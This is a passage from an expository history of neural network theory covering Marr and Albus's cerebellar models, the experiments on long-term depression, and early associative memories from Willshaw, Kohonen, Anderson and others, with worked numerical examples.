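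Mossy fibres, one of the two kinds of fibre that carry signals into the cerebellum, bring information about muscles, joints, skin and balance, and about activity in the cerebrum. They end on granule cells, tiny neurons with four or five short branches, or "claws", each of which touches one mossy fibre. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, put the number of granule cells in the human cerebellum at 50 billion, more than half the neurons in the brain. Each granule cell sends out a fibre that splits into a T and runs for two or three millimetres just under the surface, parallel to its neighbours. These parallel fibres pass through the Purkinje cells, large neurons whose branches spread into a flat fan. In the cat, about 200,000 parallel fibres cross each fan, and nearly all of them form a synapse with it. Purkinje cells provide the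 only output of the cerebellar cortex, and they inhibit the cells they reach.

The second kind of input, the climbing fibre, comes from the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Each Purkinje cell has some 200,000 weak inputs but only one climbing fibre, which winds over its branches and excites it powerfully. In both theories, the climbing fibre provides the teaching signal for memories stored at the weak inputs.

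The remaining cells are inhibitory. Golgi cells inhibit granule cells, while basket cells and stellate cells inhibit Purkinje cells.

### Recoding the input

A granule cell fires only when enough of its claws receive signals at once. A cell with four claws and a threshold of three responds to particular groups of three active mossy fibres. Marr called such a group a "codon" and treated the granule cells as a sample of all the codons in an input.

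Codons make similar inputs less similar. Suppose two inputs each activate L mossy fibres and have W of them in common. For codons of size R, the share that the two inputs have in common is roughly

(W/L)ᴿ

Two inputs that share 80 per cent of their active fibres share about 51 per cent of their codons of size 3 and 41 per cent of those of size 4. If they share half their active fibres, the figures drop to about 12 and 6 per cent.

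The granule cells' threshold has to suit the number of active mossy fibres. Marr estimated that about 7,000 mossy fibres can influence one Purkinje cell through its 200,000 granule cells. If 500 of the 7,000 are active, about 8,100 granule cells fire with a threshold of 2, about 500 with a threshold of 3, and only 15 with a threshold of 4. If 1,500 are active, almost 14,000 granule cells fire with a threshold of 3 and about 1,260 with a threshold of 4. Marr and Albus both proposed that the threshold is adjusted by the Golgi cells, which receive signals from mossy fibres and parallel fibres and inhibit the granule cells more strongly when activity rises. Albus expected them to keep about 1 per cent of the parallel fibres active, whatever the input.

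Albus called this arrangement an expansion recoder. He placed it between the simple perceptron and a perceptron with one association unit for every possible input, which needs 2ᴺ units for N input lines and cannot generalise because no two inputs share a unit. The expansion recoder needs only about 100 units per input line. Ten lines can carry 1,024 on-off patterns, and 10 active units can be chosen from 1,000 in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, so each input can have a code that shares few units with the others. Albus simulated 20 mossy fibres feeding 2,000 granule cells. When he presented two very similar inputs, some granule cells responded identically to both and others quite differently.

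### The cerebellum as a perceptron

| Cerebellum | Perceptron |
|---|---|
| Mossy fibres | Sensory units |
| Granule cells and their parallel fibres | Association units, with fixed incoming connections |
| Synapses from parallel fibres to a Purkinje cell | Adjustable weights |
| Purkinje cell | Response unit |
| Climbing fibre | Teacher |

The Golgi cells have no counterpart in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Granule cells can only excite, so the basket and stellate cells supply the inhibition that a perceptron can get from association units with negative weights.

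Albus illustrated the benefit of recoding with exclusive-or, although he did not use the name. In his example a recoder turns the response cell's two input lines into five:

| Input | Recoded input | Should the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10000 | no |
| 01 | 00100 | yes |
| 10 | 01001 | yes |
| 11 | 00010 | no |

All five weights start at 0, and the threshold stays at 1. The cell is correctly silent for 00. It is wrongly silent for 01, so the error-correction rule raises the third weight to 1. For 10, the rule raises the second and fifth weights to 1. The input 11 still gives a sum of 0, so after two corrections the cell answers all four inputs correctly. Neither correction undoes the other, because no two of the four recoded inputs share an active line. In a real cerebellum, recoded inputs would share some active lines, which slows learning but lets a response learned for one input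 carry over to similar ones.

More input fibres let a Purkinje cell learn more patterns, even when the patterns' codes overlap. A threshold unit with freely adjustable weights can usually learn any division of a set of random patterns into two classes if there are no more than about twice as many patterns as weights. By this estimate, a Purkinje cell could learn about 14,000 patterns if 7,000 mossy fibres connected to it directly, and about 400,000 with 200,000 parallel fibres.

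Marr used this machinery to explain how a practised movement becomes automatic. He supposed that each cell in the inferior olive responds to the cerebrum's command for one small "elemental" movement. During practice, the command reaches a Purkinje cell along its climbing fibre, while the mossy fibres carry the context, such as the position of the limbs. The Purkinje cell stores this context, which later sets off the elemental movement without the command. That movement changes the position of the limbs and so produces the context for the next one. Albus described the same chain, and added that an unexpected load on a muscle would change the context and could call up a different stored command, such as one for extra force.

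### How many patterns a Purkinje cell can store

Marr assumed that a synapse is either fully strengthened or has no effect. When a parallel fibre and the climbing fibre are active within about 50 to 100 milliseconds of each other, the synapse between the parallel fibre and the Purkinje cell strengthens. A stored pattern is therefore one whose active parallel fibres all have strengthened synapses. The Purkinje cell should fire when the proportion of active fibres with strengthened synapses exceeds a threshold p close to 1. The basket and stellate cells make this possible by inhibiting the Purkinje cell roughly in line with the number of active parallel fibres.

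This is a perceptron's weighted sum in another form. Let vᵢ be 1 if parallel fibre i is active, and sᵢ be 1 if its synapse is strengthened, and let both be 0 otherwise. The cell fires when

(s₁ − p)v₁ + (s₂ − p)v₂ + … > 0

With p = 0.9, a strengthened synapse has a weight of 0.1 and every other synapse has a weight of −0.9. A stored pattern with 500 active fibres gives a sum of 50. If 70 per cent of the cell's synapses are strengthened, a new random pattern of 500 fibres will activate about 350 strengthened synapses and 150 others. The sum is then about 35 − 135 = −100, so the cell does not respond.

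Marr assumed that a cell could strengthen at most 70 per cent of its synapses and still reliably tell stored patterns from new ones, and that each pattern activates a random selection of n parallel fibres. One pattern leaves a given synapse unchanged with probability 1 − n/200,000, so after x patterns the share still unstrengthened is (1 − n/200,000)ˣ. The capacity is the largest x that keeps this share above 0.3. It is 480 patterns for n = 500, the smallest number Marr thought workable, 240 for n = 1,000, and only 47 for n = 5,000. This is why, in Marr's theory, the Golgi cells have to keep activity low. Marr concluded that an average Purkinje cell probably stores more than 200 patterns.

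Marr doubted the assumption of randomness. He thought his estimate of the cell's capacity was more likely to be too low than too high, but warned that when many stored patterns overlap heavily, the cell may respond to patterns it has never stored. Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992) later simulated a Purkinje cell with 13,000 mossy fibres and 200,000 granule cells. They found Marr largely right that one cell can learn many patterns, though fewer than he had calculated.

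Albus put the capacity of a Purkinje cell at about 200,000 patterns, a thousand times Marr's figure, and attributed the difference to adjustable inhibition. But the two numbers measure different things. Albus's comes from the general theory of threshold units and is the number of patterns on a fixed list that a unit can sort correctly, given finely graded positive and negative weights and as many rounds of correction as necessary. Marr's is the number of patterns that a cell with on-off synapses can store while still rejecting nearly all the patterns it has not learned.

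### Strengthening or weakening

Marr and Albus agreed that learning occurs at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells and that the climbing fibre controls it, but they predicted opposite changes. Marr proposed that the active synapses strengthen, so the trained Purkinje cell fires more, while Albus proposed that they weaken. Since Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, Marr had to assume that the nervous system somehow converts this inhibition into a command to move.

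Albus noticed that an impulse in the climbing fibre makes a Purkinje cell fire once and then pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds. He proposed that the cell learns to pause. If parallel fibres make it fire near the end of this interval, when it should be silent, their synapses weaken. The next time the same parallel-fibre pattern arrives, the cell pauses without the climbing fibre, and the pause releases the cells it normally inhibits without any extra conversion. This learning rule matches the half of Rosenblatt's that corrects a unit for firing when it should be silent.

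Albus also argued that learning is more stable when synapses weaken than when they strengthen. Suppose a synapse gains a fifth of its strength at each pairing. After ten pairings it is about six times as strong as at the start, and each further pairing adds more than the last, until every much-used synapse reaches its maximum and the cell can no longer tell patterns apart. If it loses a fifth each time, about a tenth of its strength remains after ten pairings, and further changes are small. Practice therefore brings the cell closer to the right response without overshooting. The argument is strongest against rules in which the Purkinje cell's own firing promotes strengthening, which Marr allowed but did not require. Marr's cell still reaches its capacity eventually, though, and he suggested that synapses might slowly lose their added strength.

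If learning could only weaken the excitation of a Purkinje cell, the cell would eventually stop firing. Albus therefore proposed that the climbing fibre also weakens synapses from parallel fibres to basket cells and to most stellate cells. These cells inhibit Purkinje cells, so exciting them less has the same effect as raising a weight. Marr had predicted that learning changes no synapses in the cerebellum except those on Purkinje cells.

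Marr's main test of his theory was his prediction that the synapses would strengthen, and he wrote that if it was false, "the theory collapses". In 1982 Masao Ito, Masaki Sakurai and Pavich Tongroach published an experiment on the flocculus of rabbits, a part of the cerebellum that helps to control eye movements. They stimulated the vestibular nerve, which carries signals from the balance organ and excites Purkinje cells by way of mossy fibres and granule cells. At the same time they stimulated the inferior olive to activate the climbing fibres. They gave the nerve 20 pulses a second and the olive 4 pulses a second, for 25 seconds. Afterwards the Purkinje cells responded less to a single pulse in the nerve. The response recovered within about ten minutes, then fell again and stayed low for about an hour. The response to the opposite vestibular nerve, which they had not paired with the olive,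 did not fall.

The pathway runs through two sets of synapses, so this result alone did not show which had changed. Ito and his colleagues therefore applied glutamate, the likely transmitter of the parallel fibres, directly to the Purkinje cells while they stimulated the olive, and the cells' response to glutamate also fell. This suggested that the Purkinje cell itself had changed. The effect became known as long-term depression, and Albus (1989) wrote in *Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum* that experiments had confirmed the weakening.

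Marr's theory had failed his own test. Yet the recoding and the teaching signal work equally well whether the synapses strengthen or weaken, because Purkinje cells constantly inhibit their targets and so can send a signal by pausing. Later writers usually combine the three men's ideas as the Marr–Albus–Ito theory. Kawato and colleagues, in *50 Years Since the Marr, Ito, and Albus Models of the Cerebellum*, stress that the three models differed in important respects, though Ito acknowledged a deep debt to Marr.

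### Challenges since 1982

Long-term depression in an anaesthetised or surgically prepared animal, or in a slice of brain, does not prove that animals learn by it. In 2005, Welsh and colleagues gave rats a drug that prevents long-term depression in brain slices, and the rats still learned a conditioned blink, in which an animal learns to close its eye in time when a signal such as a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye. In 2011, Schonewille and colleagues found normal learning in mice given the drug and in genetically altered mice that appeared to lack long-term depression.

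Defenders of the theory had answers to both. Anzai and Nagao reported in 2014 that the same drug impaired the learning of eye movements in marmosets, and in 2016 Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that the altered mice did have long-term depression under some conditions. This greatly weakens the genetic evidence, but it does not show that long-term depression is necessary for all such learning. One explanation for the rodents' success is that changes at other synapses compensated, though Marr had not expected those synapses to change.

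Researchers have since found many of these other changes. *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (2025) describes how synapses from parallel fibres can strengthen as well as weaken, depending partly on how much calcium enters the Purkinje cell. Dean and colleagues (2010) argued that many models of the Marr–Albus type are in effect adaptive filters, like those built by Widrow's group and at Bell Laboratories. They also argued that the evidence for strengthening, weakening and changes at inhibitory cells fits this view well. Albus was therefore closer than Marr to being right about the inhibitory cells. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (2026), a systematic review of animal studies, concludes that long-term depression is still important but does not fully explain the conditioned blink.

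The evidence that climbing fibres are necessary for learning is stronger. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, found that even slight reductions in climbing fibre signals prevented mice from learning to blink in response to natural stimuli. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* (2025) reports an experiment on mice inside a rotating striped drum. Normal mice gradually learned to follow the stripes with their eyes, but mice hardly improved when the experimenters blocked their climbing fibres in the flocculus.

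It is less certain what teaching signal the climbing fibres carry. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that in recent experiments with rewards, the fibres' signals often showed that an outcome was surprising but not whether it was better or worse. A perceptron needs that distinction from its teaching signal, because its weights must move in opposite directions in the two cases. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes that the cerebellum learns from rewards rather than from corrections.

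For decades nobody could test the recoding directly, because granule cells are so small and tightly packed that it is difficult to record from single ones. Diedrichsen and McDougle cite one early study with negative results, followed by recent ones in which granule-cell activity was sparse and combined signals from several senses in a non-linear way, roughly as Marr had supposed. His assumption of random wiring, which he called probably false in 1969, has less support. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, traced the connections of 53 granule cells in a mouse. Each cell contacted four mossy fibre endings on average, but pairs of cells shared an ending less often than random wiring would predict, which should make their codes more distinct.

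*The cerebellum converts input data into a hyper low-resolution granule cell code* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It proposes that which granule cells are active carries no information, and that only the distribution of their firing rates matters. If so, a Purkinje cell could not store patterns in the way either theory describes. This hypothesis, however, fits poorly with the recent recordings. Diedrichsen and McDougle judge that the theory has broadly held up remarkably well, although what most of the human cerebellum does, including its large role in thinking and language, remains unexplained.

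### The 1969 theorems and the granule cell

Marr submitted his paper in December 1968, before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Albus cited the book, along with a textbook by Nilsson, as a source of proofs. He agreed with its general criticism and called the simple perceptron "hopelessly inadequate" for patterns as complex as those the nervous system probably handles.

Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to the cerebellar model. No granule cell has more than seven claws, so each is an association unit with at most seven inputs. If we leave aside the Golgi cells, whose inhibition depends on many mossy fibres at once, a Purkinje cell is a perceptron of order 7 at most, so it cannot compute the parity of eight mossy fibres. Marr recognised a limit of this kind independently. He wrote that the number of claws sets an absolute upper bound on what the cerebellum can discriminate, and that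 beyond it control must return to the cerebrum.

Neither theory needs the cerebellum to do what Minsky and Papert's theorems rule out. Minsky and Papert asked for a machine that answers a question correctly for every possible picture. A Purkinje cell has to recognise a few hundred contexts that it has encountered before, and to ignore most others. A random sample of association units is good enough for this, though it would be useless for deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. About 10¹⁴ different groups of four can be formed from 7,000 mossy fibres, and a Purkinje cell receives signals from only 200,000 granule cells. But any sizeable input will activate several hundred of those granule cells, which serve as the code for that input.

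Rosenblatt's problem with a triangle that moves across the retina also matters less in the cerebellum. Albus pointed out that a system which senses the body and controls muscles does not need to recognise the same pattern in a new position, since a signal from the elbow always arrives on the same fibres. He expected the visual cortex to need much more elaborate processing before any such recoding.

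Marr's and Albus's models train only one layer, so they avoid the problem of training two, which Widrow and the SRI group had failed to solve. Each Purkinje cell is an output unit with its own climbing fibre, which provides a teaching signal, and the connections to the granule cells stay fixed. Marr argued that training those connections would be pointless. Each granule cell serves at least 300 Purkinje cells, and if each of those stores about 200 patterns, one granule cell takes part in storing up to 60,000. Nearly every synapse from a mossy fibre would eventually be used in a stored pattern, so strengthening the synapses in use would strengthen nearly all of them.

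Marr's theory of learned movements leaves out much of the difficulty. It assumes that the cerebrum can already organise an action before the cerebellum takes it over, but does not explain how the cerebrum does so. Marr went on to develop theories of the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, and later turned against this way of explaining the brain.

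## Associative memory: Willshaw, Kohonen and Anderson

Marr's Purkinje cell recognises a context and responds with a single signal, but recalling a name at the sight of a face requires one pattern of activity to bring back another whole pattern. Around 1970, researchers in Edinburgh, Helsinki, New York and Tokyo designed networks that do this, called associative memories. An associative memory retrieves a stored pattern from a related pattern or from part of the stored pattern itself, whereas a computer needs the number of the location that holds the item.

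### Memories that survive damage

Lashley, whose findings had also influenced Rosenblatt, taught rats to run mazes and then removed pieces of their cortex. How much the rats forgot seemed to depend on how much tissue he removed, not on where it came from. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts that in 1950, after 33 years of such work, he concluded that a memory is not stored in a single place within a functional area of the cortex. He could not explain how this was possible. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes his admission that he sometimes felt driven to conclude "that learning is just not possible".

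Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's 1929 data on what rats remembered after surgery, grouping the animals by the size and location of the brain damage. Memory losses after parietal damage depended little on the total amount of tissue removed, and Thomas judged the support for Lashley's principles questionable.

The theorists wanted a memory that could survive local damage. A computer keeps each item in its own place, so damage to that place destroys the item, and a slightly wrong address leads to the wrong place. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, called such a store local. In this doctoral thesis, written at Edinburgh under the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, he set out to design distributed stores, in which each location helps to hold several items.

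The best-known distributed store at the time was the hologram. To make one, an experimenter splits a laser beam in two. One half passes through a transparency, say of a circle, and falls on a photographic plate, where it meets the other half, which comes straight from the laser. The beams reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others, and the plate records the resulting pattern. When the second beam alone shines through the developed plate, the circle appears again. Every point of the plate has received light from every point of the transparency, so a broken piece still gives a blurred image of the whole.

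Several writers compared the brain with a hologram, though holograms depend on the exact timing of waves. Van Heerden, perhaps the first to make the comparison, thought the brain would need special pulses to keep its waves in step. Longuet-Higgins at first designed an acoustic counterpart, a bank of resonators that could play back the rest of a signal after receiving part of it. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins then argued in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive.

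One of their devices used black cards with pinholes. Light passes through the holes of cards A and B and makes spots on a third card, and the experimenter punches a hole at each spot. To recover pattern A, the experimenter sends light back through the third card and card B. Each true point of A receives a ray through every hole in B, and most false points receive fewer, so a threshold removes them. If card B has shifted sideways, the device still recovers A, shifted by the same amount. Rosenblatt's simple perceptron could not generalise across positions in this way. Neurons would need complicated wiring to imitate the device, however, and Willshaw turned to a simpler network that gave up this generalisation.

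### A network of switches

In this network, the Associative Net, a set of input lines crosses a set of output lines, with a switch at every crossing. The lines stand for nerve fibres and the branches of receiving neurons, and the switches stand for synapses. All the switches start off. To store a pair of patterns, the corresponding input and output lines are activated together. Wherever two active lines cross, the switch turns on and stays on, which is an all-or-none form of Hebb's rule. During recall, only the input lines are activated. An output line fires if the number of signals reaching it through switches that are on equals the number of active input lines.

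Suppose a net has four input lines and six output lines, and every pattern has two active lines. It stores three pairs: inputs 1 and 2 with outputs 1 and 4, inputs 3 and 4 with outputs 2 and 5, and inputs 1 and 3 with outputs 3 and 4. This turns on 11 of the 24 switches.

| Input line | Output lines it now reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5 |

When inputs 1 and 2 are active, outputs 1 and 4 receive two signals each and output 3 receives one. With a threshold of 2, only outputs 1 and 4 fire, which is correct. The net also recalls the other two pairs correctly, although two of the three pairs share the switch between input 1 and output 4. If the net then stores a fourth pair, inputs 2 and 4 with outputs 3 and 6, inputs 1 and 2 also send two signals to output 3, which fires incorrectly. Storing more pairs never stops a correct output from firing, because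 switches never turn off, but it makes more and more wrong outputs fire.

Willshaw calculated how much such a net can hold. Take N input lines and N output lines, which makes N² switches, and store R pairs of random patterns with M active lines on each side. One pair turns on a given switch with probability M²/N². After R pairs, the proportion of switches that are on is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − M²/N²)ᴿ ≈ 1 − e^(−RM²/N²)

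which gives R = (N²/M²) · ln(1/(1 − p)). A wrong output line fires if all M of its switches on the active input lines happen to be on, and the probability of that is about pᴹ. Willshaw allowed an average of one wrong line per recalled pattern, so Npᴹ = 1, and hence M = log₂N / log₂(1/p).

A recalled pattern selects M lines out of N, which for very large N is worth about M · log₂N bits. Multiplying this by R, dividing by the N² switches and substituting for M gives

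bits per switch = log₂(1/p) · ln(1/(1 − p))

The information stored per switch is largest when p is ½, at ln 2, or about 0.69 bits. An on-off switch can hold at most one bit, so the net reaches 69 per cent of the maximum possible storage even though all its memories share the same switches. This figure is a limit for infinitely large nets. For a net with a million input lines and a million output lines, Willshaw found a best value of 0.55 bits per switch, with 17 active lines per pattern and 2 billion stored pairs.

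The result depends on each pattern having very few active lines. By the same formulas, a net with 1,000 input lines and 1,000 output lines can store about 6,900 pairs if 10 lines are active in each pattern, but only about 17 pairs if half the lines are active. Marr's Golgi cells keep most parallel fibres silent for a similar reason, and Willshaw pointed out that his net closely resembled the then-recent theory of the cerebellum. Each output line works like one of Marr's Purkinje cells with on-off synapses.

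A net designed to tolerate damage can store fewer pairs. If some of the switches fail, the output lines need a lower threshold so that the correct ones still fire, but then more of the wrong ones fire too. If the million-line net must tolerate the random loss of a tenth of its active switches, it can store only 370 million pairs. If it must tolerate the loss of half, it needs 84 active lines per pattern and can store 39 million pairs, about a fiftieth of what the undamaged net can hold. The calculation does not directly model Lashley's operations, because Willshaw assumed that the damage was random, whereas a surgeon removes neighbouring cells.

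The net can also store each pattern with itself, so that it can recall the whole pattern from a fragment. Willshaw found that this works most efficiently when the fragment is half the pattern, and that the information recovered then drops to about 0.35 bits per independent switch.

### Weights made from products

Graded weights can replace the switches. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, separately published almost the same network. Teuvo Kohonen was a physicist at Helsinki University of Technology, and James Anderson worked at Rockefeller University in New York. If a pair consists of an input pattern q, which Kohonen called the key, and an output pattern x, the weight from input unit i to output unit j is the sum of products over all the stored pairs:

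wⱼᵢ = xⱼqᵢ (pair 1) + xⱼqᵢ (pair 2) + …

This is Hebb's rule with the activity of both cells fixed by the experimenter. During recall, each output unit adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights, with no threshold. Write q · q′ for the result of multiplying two keys unit by unit and adding the products. When the key of pair r arrives, the output is

(qᵣ · qᵣ) xᵣ + the sum of (qₚ · qᵣ) xₚ over all other pairs p

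The term on the left is the correct pattern, multiplied by the squared length of its key. The rest, which Kohonen called crosstalk, is a mixture of the other stored patterns, each weighted by how much its key resembles the one presented. If the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different keys is zero, the crosstalk vanishes and recall is exact.

For example, suppose the key (1, 1, −1, −1) is paired with the output (3, 1), and the key (1, −1, 1, −1) with the output (−1, 2). The dot product of the two keys is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Each weight is the sum, over the two pairs, of the key element times the output element, divided by 4, the squared length of each key. The weights into the two output units are (0.5, 1, −1, −0.5) and (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, −0.75). The first key then gives 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 and 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is its stored output. The second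 key gives −1 and 2, also as stored.

If the second key is instead (1, 1, 1, −1), its dot product with the first key is 2, half the squared length of either key, so each recall also contains the other pattern at half strength.

| Key presented | Stored output | Recalled output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 2) |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) |

For the second key, even the sign of the first output is wrong. In 1972 Kaoru Nakano of the University of Tokyo published a related memory, the Associatron, which associates patterns of 1, −1 and 0 with themselves and keeps only the sign of each recalled sum. Keeping only the sign removes crosstalk weaker than the signal, so it would correct the output for the first key in this table but not for the second.

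Anderson estimated the crosstalk for random patterns. If the network stores K pairs and each output neuron has M inputs, the noise in the recalled pattern has K/M times the power of the signal. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, 100 stored pairs give noise with a tenth of the signal's power, and 1,000 pairs give as much noise as signal. Deciding whether a pattern is familiar is much easier, because the network can pool the evidence from all its N output neurons. By Anderson's formula, the ratio of signal to noise power for this task is MN/K, which is still 100 for 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each and 10,000 stored patterns. The network can therefore recognize patterns when it has stored far too many to recall them accurately, as a person can recognize a face without remembering the name.

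Neither design needs every possible connection. Kohonen simulated a retina of 140 units with 4,000 randomly chosen connections, stored two patterns, and recovered most of each pattern from part of it. He considered random wiring an advantage because the complete set of connections may be impractically large.

The capacity for exact recall is small, however, because at most n keys of n units can be orthogonal to one another. Other weights give exact recall whenever no key is a weighted sum of the others, and Widrow's LMS rule approaches these weights by repeated correction. Even with them, the network can recall at most n arbitrary pairs exactly.

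Like a single threshold unit, the linear memory cannot compute exclusive-or. Adding a second linear network after the first does not help, because two weight matrices applied in succession are equivalent to a single matrix. With a threshold on each output unit, the linear memory and Willshaw's net become single-layer networks, which can make only linearly separable distinctions between their keys. Minsky and Papert's theorems therefore apply to them if each unit receives only a limited part of the input. As in the theories of the cerebellum, these limits matter little when the task is only to recall a limited number of patterns.

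### Feedback and the brain-state-in-a-box

By 1977 Anderson was at Brown University. In *Distinctive Features, Categorical Perception, and Probability Learning*, Anderson, Silverstein and colleagues (1977) made two changes to the linear memory. They connected a group of neurons to itself, so that its output returned as input, and they limited each neuron's activity, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero or rise above some maximum. At each step, every neuron adds the feedback to its current activity, and any value beyond a limit is set to that limit. If each neuron's activity is one coordinate of a point, the limits form a box around the point, so they called the model the "brain-state-in-a-box".

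The product rule sets the feedback weights by associating each pattern with itself. Some patterns are eigenvectors of the weight matrix, which means the feedback returns the same pattern multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. Patterns that occur often acquire large eigenvalues and grow fastest. The point representing the network's activity moves until it meets a wall of the box, then along the wall, and usually ends in a corner.

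In an example with two neurons, each limited to activities between −1 and 1, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are stored with equal strength, so that feedback adds half of each neuron's activity at every step. From (0.5, 0.1), the state moves to (0.75, 0.15), then to about (1, 0.23), and reaches the corner (1, 1) on the sixth step. From the nearby point (0.5, −0.1), it ends at (1, −1). From (0.5, 0.3), it reaches (1, 1) in only three steps. The model erases differences between starting points in the same region, exaggerates differences across a boundary, and takes longest to settle when it starts near the boundary.

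Human listeners do something similar with speech sounds. The sounds "b" and "p" differ in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate. When experimenters vary this delay smoothly, listeners hear an abrupt change from one consonant to the other and find it hard to tell apart two sounds on the same side of the change. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Anderson and colleagues simulated it with eight neurons, two corners and 16 starting points between them, adding random noise to each start. The proportion of runs that ended in each corner changed steeply in the middle, and discrimination was best for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. Runs that began near the boundary needed about twice as many steps as the others. In an experiment, people's reaction times rose from about 475 milliseconds in the middle of a category to about 575 at the boundary.

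The model also reproduced an effect of repetition. After hearing one sound over and over for a minute, people tend to hear borderline sounds as the other sound in the pair, and lowering one eigenvalue moved the model's boundary in the same way. But the two corners were in place from the start, so the simulation assumed what it most needed to explain, and Anderson and colleagues presented the results for a noise level whose curves looked right. An earlier simulation is better evidence that such categories can arise by learning. A network that at first confused nine vowels gave each one its own corner after about 20,000 presentations.

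Their other application was probability learning. A subject guesses which of two lights will come on next. If the left light comes on 80 per cent of the time, always guessing left would be right most often, but people guess left on roughly 80 per cent of trials, usually slightly more. In the model, each light has a corner pattern whose eigenvalue grows when the light comes on and decays with time. A guess begins at a random point in the box, so the chance of guessing left is the share of the box from which the state moves to the left light's pattern. If r is the ratio of the two eigenvalues, with the larger on top, the chance of guessing the commoner light is

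(3r² + r³) / (1 + r)³

With no decay, r approaches 80/20 = 4 and the model guesses left about 90 per cent of the time. With decay, r is smaller, and when r is 2.5 the model guesses left 80 per cent of the time. Without learning, r is 1 and the model guesses left and right equally often. Since two adjustable constants allow anything between 50 and 90 per cent, a match with the final level of human guessing is weak evidence for the model. Anderson and colleagues also reported reasonable fits to the effects of recent events and to experiments with more than two lights, which are harder tests of the model.

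After Stephen Grossberg criticised the article, Anderson and Silverstein (1978), in *Reply to Grossberg*, described its approximations as oversimplifications made to discuss a few aspects of a very complex system. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but it gives little reason to think that the brain uses this mechanism rather than another with similar results.

### Wood's simulated lesions

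In 1978 the psychologist Charles Wood simulated Lashley's experiments on rats by removing units from the eight-unit association model and testing what the network could still recall. When each input spreads its activity evenly over all eight units, as in Anderson and colleagues' own example, it makes little difference which unit is removed. Removing any one leaves seven-eighths of the correct output and adds or subtracts an eighth of each of the other three stored outputs. Removing more units does more harm. Both effects resemble what Lashley found.

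Other inputs gave the opposite impression, that a function was localised in one unit. If two inputs differ in only one unit, removing that unit makes them identical, so the network can no longer respond to them differently. Removing any other unit does not have this effect. An experimenter who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the unit was a special centre for telling the two inputs apart and that the rest of the network did something else. Yet every unit works in the same way, and every association uses all the active units.

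Wood argued that lesion results alone do not reveal how a brain stores what it knows. The same network produced evidence for both distributed memory and localised function, depending on which inputs it had learned and which unit he removed. This result depends partly on the network's small size, since each of its eight units carries a large share of any pattern. In a large network, random damage would seldom remove every unit that distinguishes two patterns, but damage confined to one place could if neighbouring cells had similar roles, as they often do in a real cortex.

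### Marr's theory of the hippocampus

Marr's paper on the hippocampus, *Simple Memory*, appeared in 1971. The hippocampus is a curled strip of older cortex on the inner side of each temporal lobe, and people who lose it on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of new events. Marr proposed that it holds a quick, unanalysed record of the day's events, which the rest of the cortex later sorts into categories, perhaps during sleep. He estimated that it would need to store about 100,000 events, each represented by the firing of about 200 cells.

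The cortex must be able to recall a whole event from a small part of it, as when a smell brings back a scene. In Marr's theory this depends on collaterals, branches through which the output cells of the hippocampus excite one another. During an event, synapses strengthen between cells that fire together, as Hebb had proposed. Later, a fragment of the event activates some of the cells that fired during it, along with some wrong ones. The collaterals of the correct cells excite the missing cells more than they excite others. Inhibitory cells adjust the firing threshold to the amount of activity, so that only the most strongly excited cells keep firing. After a few rounds, the wrong cells have stopped firing and the missing ones have started.

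Willshaw's formulas show why a network can recall a whole event from a fragment. Suppose 100,000 cells, all connected to one another, store 100,000 events of 200 cells each. About a third of the synapses are then strong. The probability that a cell outside the event has strong synapses from all 20 cells of a fragment is about 0.33²⁰, so the expected number of wrong cells is far below one. Real hippocampal cells contact only a small proportion of the others, so recall needs a larger fragment or several rounds. Marr's own calculations allowed for incomplete wiring.

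Later experiments support parts of Marr's theory. In 1973 Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that brief bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus for hours. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues tested mice that lacked a receptor needed for such strengthening in CA3, the part of the hippocampus where collaterals are most plentiful. The mice learned to find a hidden platform in a pool and remembered its place when all the landmarks around the pool were present. When most of the landmarks were gone, normal mice still found it but the altered mice did much worse, as the theory predicts.

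### From Amari and Little to Hopfield

A memory with feedback returns to a stored pattern only if the pattern is stable, meaning that each unit's weighted sum keeps it in its current state. Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer in Tokyo, analysed this stability in 1972. His network consisted of interconnected threshold units with weights set by the product rule. He derived conditions under which a stored pattern is stable and attracts nearby patterns, so that the network corrects small errors. He also showed how to store sequences by linking each pattern to the next.

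William Little, a physicist at Stanford, came to similar networks in 1974 through magnetism. A neuron that fires or stays silent resembles an atomic magnet that points up or down, and neurons influence one another much as neighbouring magnets do. Little's neurons fired with a certain probability, as heat makes magnets flip at random, and he asked when a network could hold a state much longer than a single nerve signal lasts. Willshaw notes that Cragg and Temperley had already described groups of neurons as collections of magnets in 1954.

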